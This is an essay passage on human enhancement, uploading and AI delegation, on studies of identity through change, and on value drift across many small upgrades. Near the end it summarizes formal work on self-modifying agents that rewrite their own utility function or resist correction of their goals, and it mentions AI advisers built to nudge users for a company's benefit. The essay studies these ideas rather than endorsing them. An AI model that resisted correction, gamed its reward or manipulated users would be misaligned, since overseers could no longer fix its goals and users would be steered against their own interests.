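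AI will presumably help with all this research, and it has already made tracing neurons much faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Enhancing human brains requires many such experiments, including trials on people that may take years. So superintelligent AI will probably arrive well before anyone can match it by changing their brain. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligence might not be able to upload people.

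### The slow brain

One argument, which the OpenAI employee known as roon restated in June 2026, is that even if implants eventually worked very well, the slow biological part would still hold back a combination of brain and machine. If so, people could get closer to parity with AI only by using less of their brains.

Computer engineers use similar reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component can speed up a whole system. If the brain has to do a share *b* of the work, one step after another with the machine, and the machine does the rest *k* times faster than a brain would, the combination is faster than a brain alone by a factor of

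1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*).

However fast the machine is, this can't exceed 1/*b*.

| Share of the work that the brain must do | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times |

To get through a year's thinking in a day, someone would have to leave less than 0.3% of it to their brain.

One reply is that the machine would become part of the person. The two hemispheres of a brain already work together as one mind, and a computer with equally rich connections might act like a third hemisphere. If it did 99.9% of the thinking, the person might hardly notice when the other two died. This may be right, but it describes a kind of gradual replacement, which wouldn't help someone who chose an implant because they believed they couldn't survive without their brain.

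In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto in favor of brain–computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) thinks the bottleneck is instead the keyboards and screens people use to steer AI, which are too slow, and that implants would let human values and intentions reach the machine directly. A faster connection would help people who know what they want but can't express it quickly enough, though it would do much less for someone who needs a week to decide. Pugnet also hopes that interfaces will eventually expand the mind itself, but that again raises the question of how much of the work the brain would still do.

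The argument about the slow brain seems sound for tasks in which the brain has to do a fixed share of the work, but many tasks aren't like that. The head of a company may spend an hour a week on a factory where the staff work thousands of hours, and the factory doesn't slow down to her pace. She decides what it should make and deals with the occasional crisis. A brain could similarly do a tiny share of the thinking and still have a large influence on the result. But someone in that position wouldn't need an implant, since they could give instructions out loud.

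### Keeping up through AI that acts for people

This suggests a way to keep up without changing the human mind. People could have AI systems work, negotiate and plan for them. If their AI were as capable as anyone else's, they might get much of what they wanted from matching superintelligent AI themselves.

It is doubtful whether this would count as parity. *AI as IA* distinguishes enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from augmentation, which only helps them get better results. A calculator gives its owner the right answer without improving their arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty when they define superintelligence by comparison with humans. If everything people do with their tools counted as human performance, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The researchers reject this as against the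 spirit of the definition.

Under the extended-mind thesis, the AI could count as part of the person. The philosopher Andy Clark, who proposed the thesis with Chalmers in 1998, holds that objects outside the head can be part of someone's mind. According to *AI as IA*, Clark requires that the object be reliably available and typically used, that the person accept what it supplies more or less automatically, and that they can easily get the information when they need it. A notebook might meet these conditions for a man with a failing memory. *AI as IA* applies them to Theodore, whose AI adviser goes everywhere with him and whose moral advice he always takes without hesitation. If the thesis is true, one could say that Theodore himself is reasoning about ethics whenever the adviser is.

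Theodore's adviser qualifies as part of his mind because he accepts its advice automatically, but that also leaves him defenseless if it is designed to serve someone else's interests. *AI as IA* warns that a company could design an adviser to nudge users toward choices that benefit the company. Theodore would accept those suggestions as readily as any others. Checking the advice carefully would make him safer, but the adviser would then look less like part of his mind and more like an outside source he consults.

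The thesis also creates a problem for people who want to reach parity without changing. If a superintelligent adviser is part of Theodore's mind, then his mind has changed enormously, and a machine now does nearly all his thinking. Theodore might then have parity, or something close to it, but people can't use the thesis to argue that he reached it without changing.

If the thesis is false, Theodore has a representative, which is often a good thing to have. *AI as IA* sees nothing wrong with leaving investment decisions to a trusted adviser, since few people value making those decisions for their own sake. But it objects to someone always deferring on serious moral choices and being able only to repeat the reasons the device gives. Such a person would arguably have failed to develop an important part of themselves. The same is true of a population that approves its AI's plans without being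 able to follow them, and though the AI may represent these people very well, they aren't its equals.

People with unchanged minds could check some of a superintelligent AI's work without understanding it. AI systems now write many mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer program verify each step. People can also judge a plan by its results, as patients judge surgeons, or ask a rival company's AI to look for mistakes. These methods work less well when a bad result would be irreversible, or when people disagree about what to aim for, since no program can verify, for example, that a treaty is fair.

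*AI as IA* also discusses an adviser that would act like Socrates, prompting its user to think more carefully instead of supplying conclusions. This seems better for the user's own judgment, but the user still has to do the thinking, which brings back the problem of speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this problem by imagining the last century's events squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare this to a century of ordinary length in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, but the speed of human brains would still limit good decisions.

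People could avoid that limit by letting their AI decide without them. They would then depend on their instructions being right and on the AI being able to compete with less scrupulous rivals, which it could do if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't leave everything to superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before it does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand.

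Delegation therefore gives people influence without making them the AI's equals. That may be enough to remain a stakeholder, since a party can have a recognized say without being as clever as the others. Guardians represent children, and a voter who knows no economics has the same vote as a professor. But those arrangements rely on other humans to notice when a guardian steals or an official ignores the vote. People represented by an AI far more capable than they are would also need a way to notice when it acted against their interests or ignored their wishes, and to replace it.

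### The time it takes to grow up

Nesov argues that people needn't remain behind AIs forever, because originally-human minds have the same potential in the long run. AIs would be ahead at first because they have the advantages of digital hardware, while humans have no way to upload. Later there would be recipes for building new superintelligences from scratch, but an individual might take much longer to grow to that level while remaining themselves, in ways they personally endorse.

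This second disadvantage would apply equally to an uploaded human and to an early human-level AI that cared about its own character, because it does not depend on biology. The designers of a new mind can choose whatever structure works best, whereas someone who already exists and wants to remain who they are can make only the changes they would accept. Nesov therefore thinks that newly built superintelligences could also leave early AIs behind, and that early AIs would share humans' interest in being allowed to grow at their own pace.

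His claim about equal potential is plausible for minds that can keep adding to themselves on digital hardware, but nobody knows how far a mind organized like a human's can grow. Such a mind might need a different architecture long before it matched the strongest AI. If so, growing up slowly would give the person time to consider each change, but it wouldn't reduce the total change.

An upload could shorten the wait by running faster, fitting centuries of growing up into a few calendar years. A cautious upload might speed up first and then gradually change how it thinks. It would still need someone to supply the hardware and protect it in the meantime. Otherwise, a newly built superintelligence could take the resources long before the upload was ready to use them.

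### How much change each kind of parity needs

The table shows the least change that might be enough for different aims.

| What someone wants to match | Least change that might do it |
|---|---|
| Particular results, such as a proof or a diagnosis | None, if they can use AI and check its work |
| Influence over decisions | None, if AI represents them faithfully and they can replace it |
| Memory and knowledge | Implants that write to the brain, or a move to digital hardware |
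| Speed of thought | Replacement of nearly all the brain's work, with no necessary change of character |
| Copying and shared learning | A digital mind that can divide and merge |
| Quality of thought | Moderate enhancement if the AI is slightly ahead, or a new mental architecture if it is far ahead |

Only the last four rows are about matching the AI, because in the first two the person just uses the AI's abilities. Matching superintelligence in speed, scope and quality together would take a deep transformation. Chalmers is therefore probably right that people who wanted to keep up in the long run would have to give up their biological core, but people who only wanted good results and a say in decisions might not have to change at all.

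## What surveys, experiments and brain implants show about identity through change

Nobody has uploaded a human mind or made one superintelligent, so evidence about survival has to come from smaller or imaginary changes. Researchers have polled philosophers, asked the public to judge invented cases, and questioned the families of people whose minds have changed a great deal. Some patients with brain implants have also described feeling different. These reports can help predict whether relatives, neighbors and officials would keep treating an enhanced person as the person they knew, but they can't establish whether that person has survived.

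### A poll of philosophers

Chalmers and fellow philosopher David Bourget have twice organized the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their views on well-known questions. Of the 931 philosophers who took part in 2009, about 34% favored a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological view. Another 12% favored a "further-fact" view, on which being the same person is a fact beyond all the facts about body and mind, as it would be if people had souls. The rest gave some other answer or skipped the question.

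The survey also asked about a teletransporter like the one that sends Parfit to Mars. The blog post *Who Are You?* reports that 337 philosophers accepted or leaned toward survival, 290 accepted or leaned toward death, and 304 did neither. It adds that respondents were given only the words "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?"

In 2020 the PhilPapers survey's organizers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. About 1,000 of them answered a new question, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*).

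| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The shift among philosophers toward seeing teletransportation as death was smaller than the table suggests. The 2020 survey covered a wider group than the 2009 survey, and its headline figures leave out people who skipped a question. Among respondents from departments comparable to those of 2009, counting those who skipped the question, the share choosing survival went from 36.2% to 36.0% and the share choosing death from 31.1% to 34.3%.

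A smaller share of philosophers thought a person would survive uploading than thought so of the teletransporter, which produces a living brain at the other end. Many philosophers therefore seem to worry about the move to silicon as well as the copying. The samples differed, because the uploading question went to a random sixth of respondents and to anyone who volunteered for extra questions, but the random sixth gave much the same answers as the whole group.

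More surprisingly, 44% of respondents in 2020 favored a psychological view of identity, usually considered the most friendly to uploading, but only 27.5% thought that a person survives uploading. If the people who answered the uploading question were typical, more than a third of those who favored the psychological view did not choose survival. Some may think that a mind's continuity must have the right kind of cause. Others may doubt that uploads would be conscious; only 39% accepted that some future AI systems will be.

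Agar advised people to take seriously the chance that well-informed opponents are right. Among philosophers who said uploading would be either survival or death, 66% said death. Someone who took that as their own risk of dying would need life as an upload to score about 300, on the scale where an enhanced biological life scores 100, for uploading to be the better bet. The share of philosophers who hold a view is a crude estimate of its probability, and the survey's organizers don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth. But a company selling uploading could not honestly tell customers that the experts expect them to survive.

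The poll is less informative about gradual uploading because "replaced" could describe a process that takes a hundred months, like Dave's, or one that happens in an instant. A philosopher who agreed with Weber that the pace matters would not have known which answer to give. The question also doesn't cover making the emulation smarter afterward.

### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

Most of the people deciding whether to accept an enhanced neighbor would be ordinary people, not philosophers. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which parts of the mind ordinary people consider essential to who someone is.

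In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, and 3.7 when he lost either the memories of his life or his desires. When he lost his moral conscience, it was 4.8. Since 4 was neutral, even these readers were on average only slightly inclined to say that the patient was no longer Jim.

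In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. Scores for memories varied widely, however. Losing memories of the commute to work scored 22%, and losing cherished memories of time with parents 53%. Being unable to recognize celebrities scored 19%, and being unable to recognize loved ones 69%.

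Most of these participants would therefore probably say that an upgrade had changed someone enormously if it erased their conscience and their memories of their children's faces, even if it kept 95% of their psychological links and so might look very safe. Erasing memories of ten years of commuting would destroy many more links but bother hardly anyone.

The results look encouraging for people who want to become more intelligent. In another experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits would be more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89% of the trials where it was an option, but intelligence in only 38%. In the last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. Becoming cruel scored 71%, compared with 39% for getting better at planning ahead, 38% for remembering experiences more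 vividly, and 32% for getting better at multitasking.

A friend who came back somewhat cleverer and just as kind would probably still seem like the same friend. But nobody asked participants about a friend whose intelligence had grown by as much as the gap between a mouse and Einstein. Participants may also have assumed that a cleverer friend would still care about the same people, which Agar doubts.

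Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the central finding in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications. Other researchers have found the same pattern in children aged eight to ten. But according to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral changes less extra weight, and sometimes none. This gives some support to Agar's view that enhanced people's own approval counts for little.

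A more basic objection is that participants, like the people who discuss Baffles, may be talking about character rather than survival. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, a review of this research, discusses doubts about whether the experiments measure identity in the strict sense. The two meanings are hard to separate in English, but Lithuanian has a phrase for each, *tas pats* for one and the same thing and *toks pats* for a thing of the same kind. When Berniunas and Dranseika (2016) made the distinction explicit, their Lithuanian participants were more willing to say that someone who had lost their memories was still the same person.

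Strohminger and Nichols reply that people seem to think a changed person can survive in part, as Parfit did. That may be so, but a scale from 0% to 100% encourages people to report how much someone has changed. A rating of 61% probably doesn't mean the participant thought the person was mostly dead.

### Families who have watched someone change

Invented stories also leave out the ties between people in real life. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses and partners, who were close to someone with a degenerative brain disease. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically impairs memory, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others' feelings. The remaining 58, the comparison group, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

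| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so general disability can't explain why relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest loss of identity. When the researchers estimated the effect of each kind of change while accounting for the others, moral change had by far the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived loss of identity, compared with 0.15 for difficulty with language. Memory loss, depression and changes in personality traits unrelated to morality had no measurable effect.

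This is better evidence than the stories about Jim, but it probably exaggerates the difference between morality and memory. The researchers measured moral change with fifteen traits and memory loss with a single rating of severity, which is usually a noisier measure. The number of traits can't be the whole explanation, since personality change was also measured with fifteen traits and had no measurable effect either. But one relative supplied all the answers about each patient, and a wife whose husband had become cruel might have rated him worse on everything. The participants were also volunteers from online support groups.

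The study also shows that a feeling of lost identity can exist alongside a continuing relationship. Some of these people said that the patient could seem like a stranger, yet 79% of all participants dealt with the patient every day. They had not concluded that the patient had died and been replaced by someone else. However, the feeling statistically accounted for the damage that the diseases did to relationships. An enhanced person who had lost their old concern for others might similarly remain part of the family but be much less welcome in it.

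### Changes for better and for worse

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a mild-mannered American railroad worker. He became so impulsive and foul-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often use the story to show that a large enough change breaks identity.

The philosopher Kevin Tobia suspected that judgments about identity depend on more than the size of a change. He gave people one of two versions of the story, in which Phineas changes either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they agreed with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed in some respects but is still the same person, or with Bart, who thinks Phineas is gone and somebody else is there. Tobia reports in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* that both the size and the direction of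 a change affect these judgments, and that people are more inclined to think the original person is gone when the change is for the worse.

This is a strong reason not to use such judgments as evidence about survival. If turning a kind man cruel ends his existence, an equally large change from cruel to kind should do so too. Participants seem to be partly reporting whether they approve of the change. The ambiguity of "same person" can't easily explain the result, because Art and Bart spelled out the difference between changing and being replaced.

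LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* raises the same suspicion about one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates plans to give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. In middle age he asks her to release him, and she may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married. This seems to show that a change of ideals can create a new person. But if he had planned to keep the land and grew generous later, it is much harder to imagine his wife, out of loyalty to his younger self, refusing to let him give it away.

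*Investigating the Moral Self* describes work by Prinz and Nichols in which moral changes, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. If an upgrade made someone much more moral, their friends might still doubt that they were the same person.

People also disagree about which changes are improvements. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two earlier studies with 803 Americans. Participants were more likely to say that a change reflected someone's "true self", meaning who they really are deep down, when the change was morally good. The effect was still large, though it was about half the size reported in the original study by one measure and two-thirds by another.

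The second study used changes that people judge differently depending on their politics. Participants saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own political morals. The effect was much larger than in the original, at 0.35 compared with 0.04 on a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1.

These results suggest how people might argue over an enhanced person. If a conservative senator became a socialist after an upgrade, her new allies might say that greater intelligence had revealed her true self, while her old allies might say that a company had replaced her with someone else. Neither side would need a theory of personal identity to reach its conclusion, and they might still disagree even if they agreed on the medical facts.

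### What people would choose to change

People may be careful about which of their traits they enhance. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. They considered empathy and kindness the most fundamental.

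If people still had this preference when brain upgrades became available, they would start with memory and attention and leave their consciences alone. Their friends would have little reason to think they had become somebody else. But the preference protects people only from changes they knowingly choose. Someone reluctant to buy drugs that alter kindness might still buy a better memory and, as a side effect, gradually stop caring about their sister.

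People's reluctance to enhance fundamental traits also seems easy to overcome. Riis and colleagues found that people were more interested in enhancing such a trait when an advertisement said the drug would enable their fundamental self than when it said the same drug would enhance it. The new wording eliminated the preference for altering less fundamental traits. A company selling something like Merge would therefore have a reason to promise customers that they would become more fully themselves. Turner and Schneider propose making sellers disclose the dispute about identity, but such a promise would work against that disclosure.

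How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

There is less direct evidence about attitudes to uploading. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports on people interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Respondents said how much they cared about various versions of their future selves. Concern fell as the versions became stranger, but 43% said they cared just as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today.

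The survey's author found this baffling and wondered whether these people would really treat a 1% risk to that distant upload as seriously as a 1% risk of dying today. Probably few would, since most people don't care that steadily even about themselves at eighty. The figure doesn't generalize to the public, because people who plan to have their heads frozen are unusually hopeful about technology. It does suggest that the first people to upload would mostly be those who already expect to survive, so everyone else could learn very little from their satisfaction afterward.

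### Patients with implants

Only people with brain implants can report firsthand what it is like to live with a machine in the brain. The largest group has deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and a small generator sends current through them. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for psychiatric illness.

Patients report different effects of deep brain stimulation on their sense of self. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 29 patients whose movement had improved greatly after the operation. Nineteen said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. De Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming More Oneself?*, interviewed 18 people who had received the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some felt more like themselves once their symptoms eased.

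It is hard to say how common either experience is. In *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles. They found that ethicists were writing more and more about how stimulation changes the self while studies of patients remained scarce, and concluded that much of the debate rested on speculation. Their criticism is fair, but a shortage of studies doesn't show that the changes are rare. Interviews with a few dozen people can establish that some patients feel estranged from themselves, but not how much of this is due to the stimulation rather than the disease, changes in medication, or suddenly being well enough to leave a bad marriage.

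There is even less evidence about brain–computer interfaces. Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them when a seizure was likely. The device gave some of them a stronger sense of self and of control. It distressed others, and the researchers described a rupture in identity. These reactions are strikingly strong, given how little a warning light adds to a mind. Some of the reaction may have come from being constantly reminded that they were ill, which would not happen to someone who bought an implant to improve their memory.

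Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, think that implants for healthy people would raise fundamental questions about conscious selfhood. Patients' experience is an uncertain guide to those questions. A patient who says "I'm myself again" is usually comparing life with the implant to life before the illness, and relatives who remember the earlier person can say whether they agree. Someone who became superintelligent might also say that they had finally become themselves, but there would be no earlier superintelligent self to compare them with.

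## Whether many small approved steps preserve human values

A person could survive every upgrade and still no longer care about anything they used to care about. Chalmers thinks enhanced and uploaded humans would probably at least start with the basic values of the people they came from. Their other values might change with their circumstances. For example, an upload that wants to survive may come to care more about uploads than other people do.

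But Chalmers warns that starting with good values doesn't guarantee keeping them through a long series of improvements. In a crisis, people might need a much more powerful mind immediately and have no time to get its values right, and even careful changes can have unforeseen effects. A powerful mind could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, Chalmers wouldn't expect humans to survive in the long run.

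### Growth and drift

Few adults would want the values they had at fifteen, so a change in values isn't automatically a loss. Whether the change is growth or value drift depends on whether the earlier self would accept it on reflection.

This distinction is hard to apply to the choices L. A. Paul describes, which change the preferences people use to judge them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the resulting experiences also teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Nobody could therefore fully imagine the result of a major upgrade beforehand. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) gives the example of people who have a child and then prefer having had that particular child. Such a choice may even change people's higher-order preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences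 to have.

If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child and been just as glad of that one. Their gladness is therefore no evidence that they chose the right month. But nobody thinks parenthood has corrupted them either, so a change that causes people to approve of it isn't necessarily value drift.

Agnes Callard's *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) considers the same problem from the perspective of the person who wants to change. If her new values are continuous with her old ones, she hardly seems to be changing, and if they aren't, it is hard to see how her earlier self could have brought them about. Callard's solution to this dilemma is that people can pursue a value before they fully grasp it. *Proleptic Reasons* gives the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music, who knows that her present appreciation is defective and wants to improve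 it. This usually takes a long time. Thomason's review of Callard's book *Aspiration* explains that people who become parents imagine parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children, and that the moment of decision is only one part of a longer change.

Callard's music student can say beforehand what is wrong with her outlook, which is a useful sign of growth. If a man thinks he cares too much about money and an upgrade halves that concern, he has probably grown. Halving a mother's love for her children is a change of the same size, but she has drifted.

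Callard's account also makes growth harder to test for. She holds that the student's reason for studying can't be derived from her present desires, however rationally she extends them. So a test based only on what someone's present desires would support, given all the facts, would rule out some real growth. The earlier self might have to learn the new value gradually to appreciate it, but drift could also be gradual.

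### A hundred approved steps

Suppose a woman plans to upgrade her mind many times. Her concern for people who stay unenhanced starts with a weight of 100 points. Each version of her will accept a successor whose concern is within 5 points of her own, perhaps because the upgrade has other benefits or because nobody can measure her concern more precisely. Each upgrade lowers her concern by 1 point.

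Every upgrade passes easily, but the original woman would accept a weight no lower than 95, so she would reject every version after the fifth. After 100 upgrades the weight is zero, so the mind that began as hers no longer cares about the people she wanted to protect.

This can happen because approval, unlike identity, isn't transitive. The woman can approve of her successor, and her successor can approve of the next version, without the woman approving of that version. So being sure that people survive gradual change is no reason to think their values do.

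A family that moved its six o'clock dinner five minutes later each week would be eating at midnight in under a year and a half, though nobody would mind any single change. In practice, somebody would remember that dinner used to be at six. The woman would remember her old concern too, but she would judge it by her present values, and at a weight of 50 she might think she had once been rather sentimental.

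The direction of the changes matters more than their size. If each upgrade were equally likely to add or remove a point, 100 upgrades would typically produce a net change of about 10 points, and a net change of 100 points would typically take about 10,000 upgrades. Small errors that always go in the same direction are much more dangerous, and competition might cause such errors.

The drift in values also depends on each version of the woman considering only the next upgrade. If the original woman could foresee all hundred upgrades, she would refuse the first or insist on a stopping point.

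### Tests that could stop the slide

The table shows what several rules would do to the woman's concern if each upgrade still removed 1 point.

| Rule | Final weight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version must approve | 0 | The original values can disappear |
| The original must approve | 95 | Moral progress may stop |
| Most earlier versions must approve | 91 | Someone has to keep and consult many copies |
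| The latest version may reverse any upgrade | 0 | A changed mind may not want to go back |
| Only one upgrade a year | 0, after a century | Others may get far ahead |

Only the rules that consult early versions stop the slide, and these could also stop changes we would want. If a slave trader in 1700 had been able to bind all his later selves to his original values, he would still be trading slaves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists slavery, civil rights and attitudes to women among the subjects on which the world's moral views have improved, though it adds that we would naturally think so, since the same history produced our own values. Our present values may also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that gives us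 reason to distrust them. If those arguments are right, a veto for the original would preserve the errors that evolution left in our values.

People could reduce this drawback by protecting only a few values and letting the rest change. Germany's constitution, for example, bars any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity, but lawmakers can change most other parts. However, people can protect the wrong things. The US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

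A stored copy of the original would be more flexible than a written rule because it could ask questions and hear arguments, but it might not understand the answers. Forethought compares this sort of difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest could perhaps learn, but after enough lessons about computers and modern life he might no longer think like a Sumerian priest, which would make his approval less useful as a check. A copy might also be a conscious person, and it would then be ethically questionable to keep it switched off for a century and wake it to vote.

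The later versions would also be more intelligent than the copy and might talk it into approving changes. Omohundro (2009) warned in *AGI-08 Talk* that an intelligent machine with a reason to modify itself would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. An enhanced person who wanted the next upgrade badly enough might do the same. The copy would therefore need advisers who didn't benefit from its decision.

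Being able to reverse an upgrade is a safeguard only if someone wants to reverse it. By the sixth upgrade, the woman's old concern is 6 points away from her present one, so by her own rule she would refuse to go back. A better arrangement would automatically return her to her earlier state after a month, with a record of what she had done. She would then decide whether to make the change permanent. But she would lose any understanding that her old mind couldn't hold, and the enhanced woman might regard the return as a kind of death. The return also couldn't undo anything she had done to other people during the month.

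Going slowly gives other people time to notice what an upgrade has changed. Chalmers suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion" in which the first enhanced systems strongly dislike creating further ones, so that researchers can study each generation before permitting the next. He calls this approach very far from foolproof. For an enhanced person, a pause would help most if relatives or doctors could look for changes in behavior and stop the next upgrade.

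### Why an ideal agent protects its goals

Some researchers have studied self-modification mathematically, usually with AI in mind. They describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how much the agent wants it.

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. In his talk on the paper, he imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against everything the original wanted, so the original has good reason to prevent the change. It has this reason even without any special attachment to its own character, as long as it sees that a successor with other goals would serve its current goals less well.

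Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, storing the function might take so much space that deleting unused parts was worthwhile, or the agent might gain by visibly adding a desire for revenge to deter other agents from harming it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds two more cases. A very poor system might accept payment for altering its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a beaten army's systems might accept changes that kept some of their goals if the alternative was destruction. These two cases seem the most relevant to enhanced humans. For example, an upload that couldn't pay for its hardware might knowingly accept money to give up some of its values.

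In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, an agent chooses at each step how to act in the world and how to modify itself. It can change either the rule it will use to choose its next action or its utility function. They compared three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges the future by | How it predicts its later actions | Result |
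|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Makes no difference to the result | Adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Assumes that it won't change | Doesn't care about modifications, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Takes its modifications into account | Makes only harmless modifications |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The hedonistic agent makes the function return the highest score whatever happens, so it no longer needs to win. The realistic agent sees that its future self would then play worse chess, and leaves the function alone. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had reached a similar conclusion about agents that modify themselves only when they expect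 a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues proved, without that restriction, that if a realistic agent starts by choosing optimally, every later version will also choose optimally according to the original goals.

People considering an upgrade can make the same mistakes as the hedonistic and ignorant agents. Someone who asks only "Will I be happy with it afterward?" reasons like the hedonistic agent. Someone who plans what to do with a better memory, without considering that they might then want to do something else, reasons like the ignorant one. Someone reasoning realistically would ask whether their present self would be pleased with what their changed self would do.

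But the realistic agent is also very conservative. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist correction. If they intended it to learn better values over time, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Here the agent's own good reasoning freezes moral progress, even though nobody has given an old copy a veto.

### When a good agent makes small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent makes perfect decisions. Greater intelligence could hardly improve those decisions, so the theorem doesn't apply to anyone who needs an upgrade to decide better.

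Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when decisions are only nearly perfect. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step. It also discounts the future, so that a benefit one step away counts only γ times as much as the same benefit now, where γ is less than 1. Its choices may fall short of the best available by up to a small amount, ε. In the worst case, the value that the agent stands to lose from step *t* onward is

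ε / γ^(*t*−1),

until it has lost everything it could have achieved, which is 1/(1 − γ).

The agent's choices at the start can lose it at most ε of value by its own measure. But it discounts a loss at step *t* by γ^(*t*−1), so a large loss far in the future can fit within that limit. If γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.5% of the attainable value at step 1, about 6% at step 50, 80% at step 100, and all of it by step 105.

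Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model than imperfect judgment, which might lead an agent with the right goals to modify itself into something that has abandoned them. An agent that decides perfectly but is slightly wrong about its goals, the world or how much to discount the future does not get worse over time. It consistently pursues its slightly wrong goals. For instance, if it misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.001, with the same γ it can lose at most 0.2% of the attainable value, whether after one step or a thousand.

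These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. The loss also depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.999 and the same ε, the worst-case loss grows by only about 10% in the first hundred steps, so an enhanced person who cared about the distant future nearly as much as the present would be much safer than one who didn't. The model also assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside can correct it. The result is therefore a good reason to let friends, doctors or stored copies of the person block a modification.

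### Minds without a list of goals

Humans fit these models poorly because we have no explicit utility function to protect. The online comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* points out that our values aren't "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls". Anyone trying to infer them has to decide what to do when a person says different things at different times, and even which atoms count as part of the person, so two careful researchers could study the same man and disagree about what he valued.

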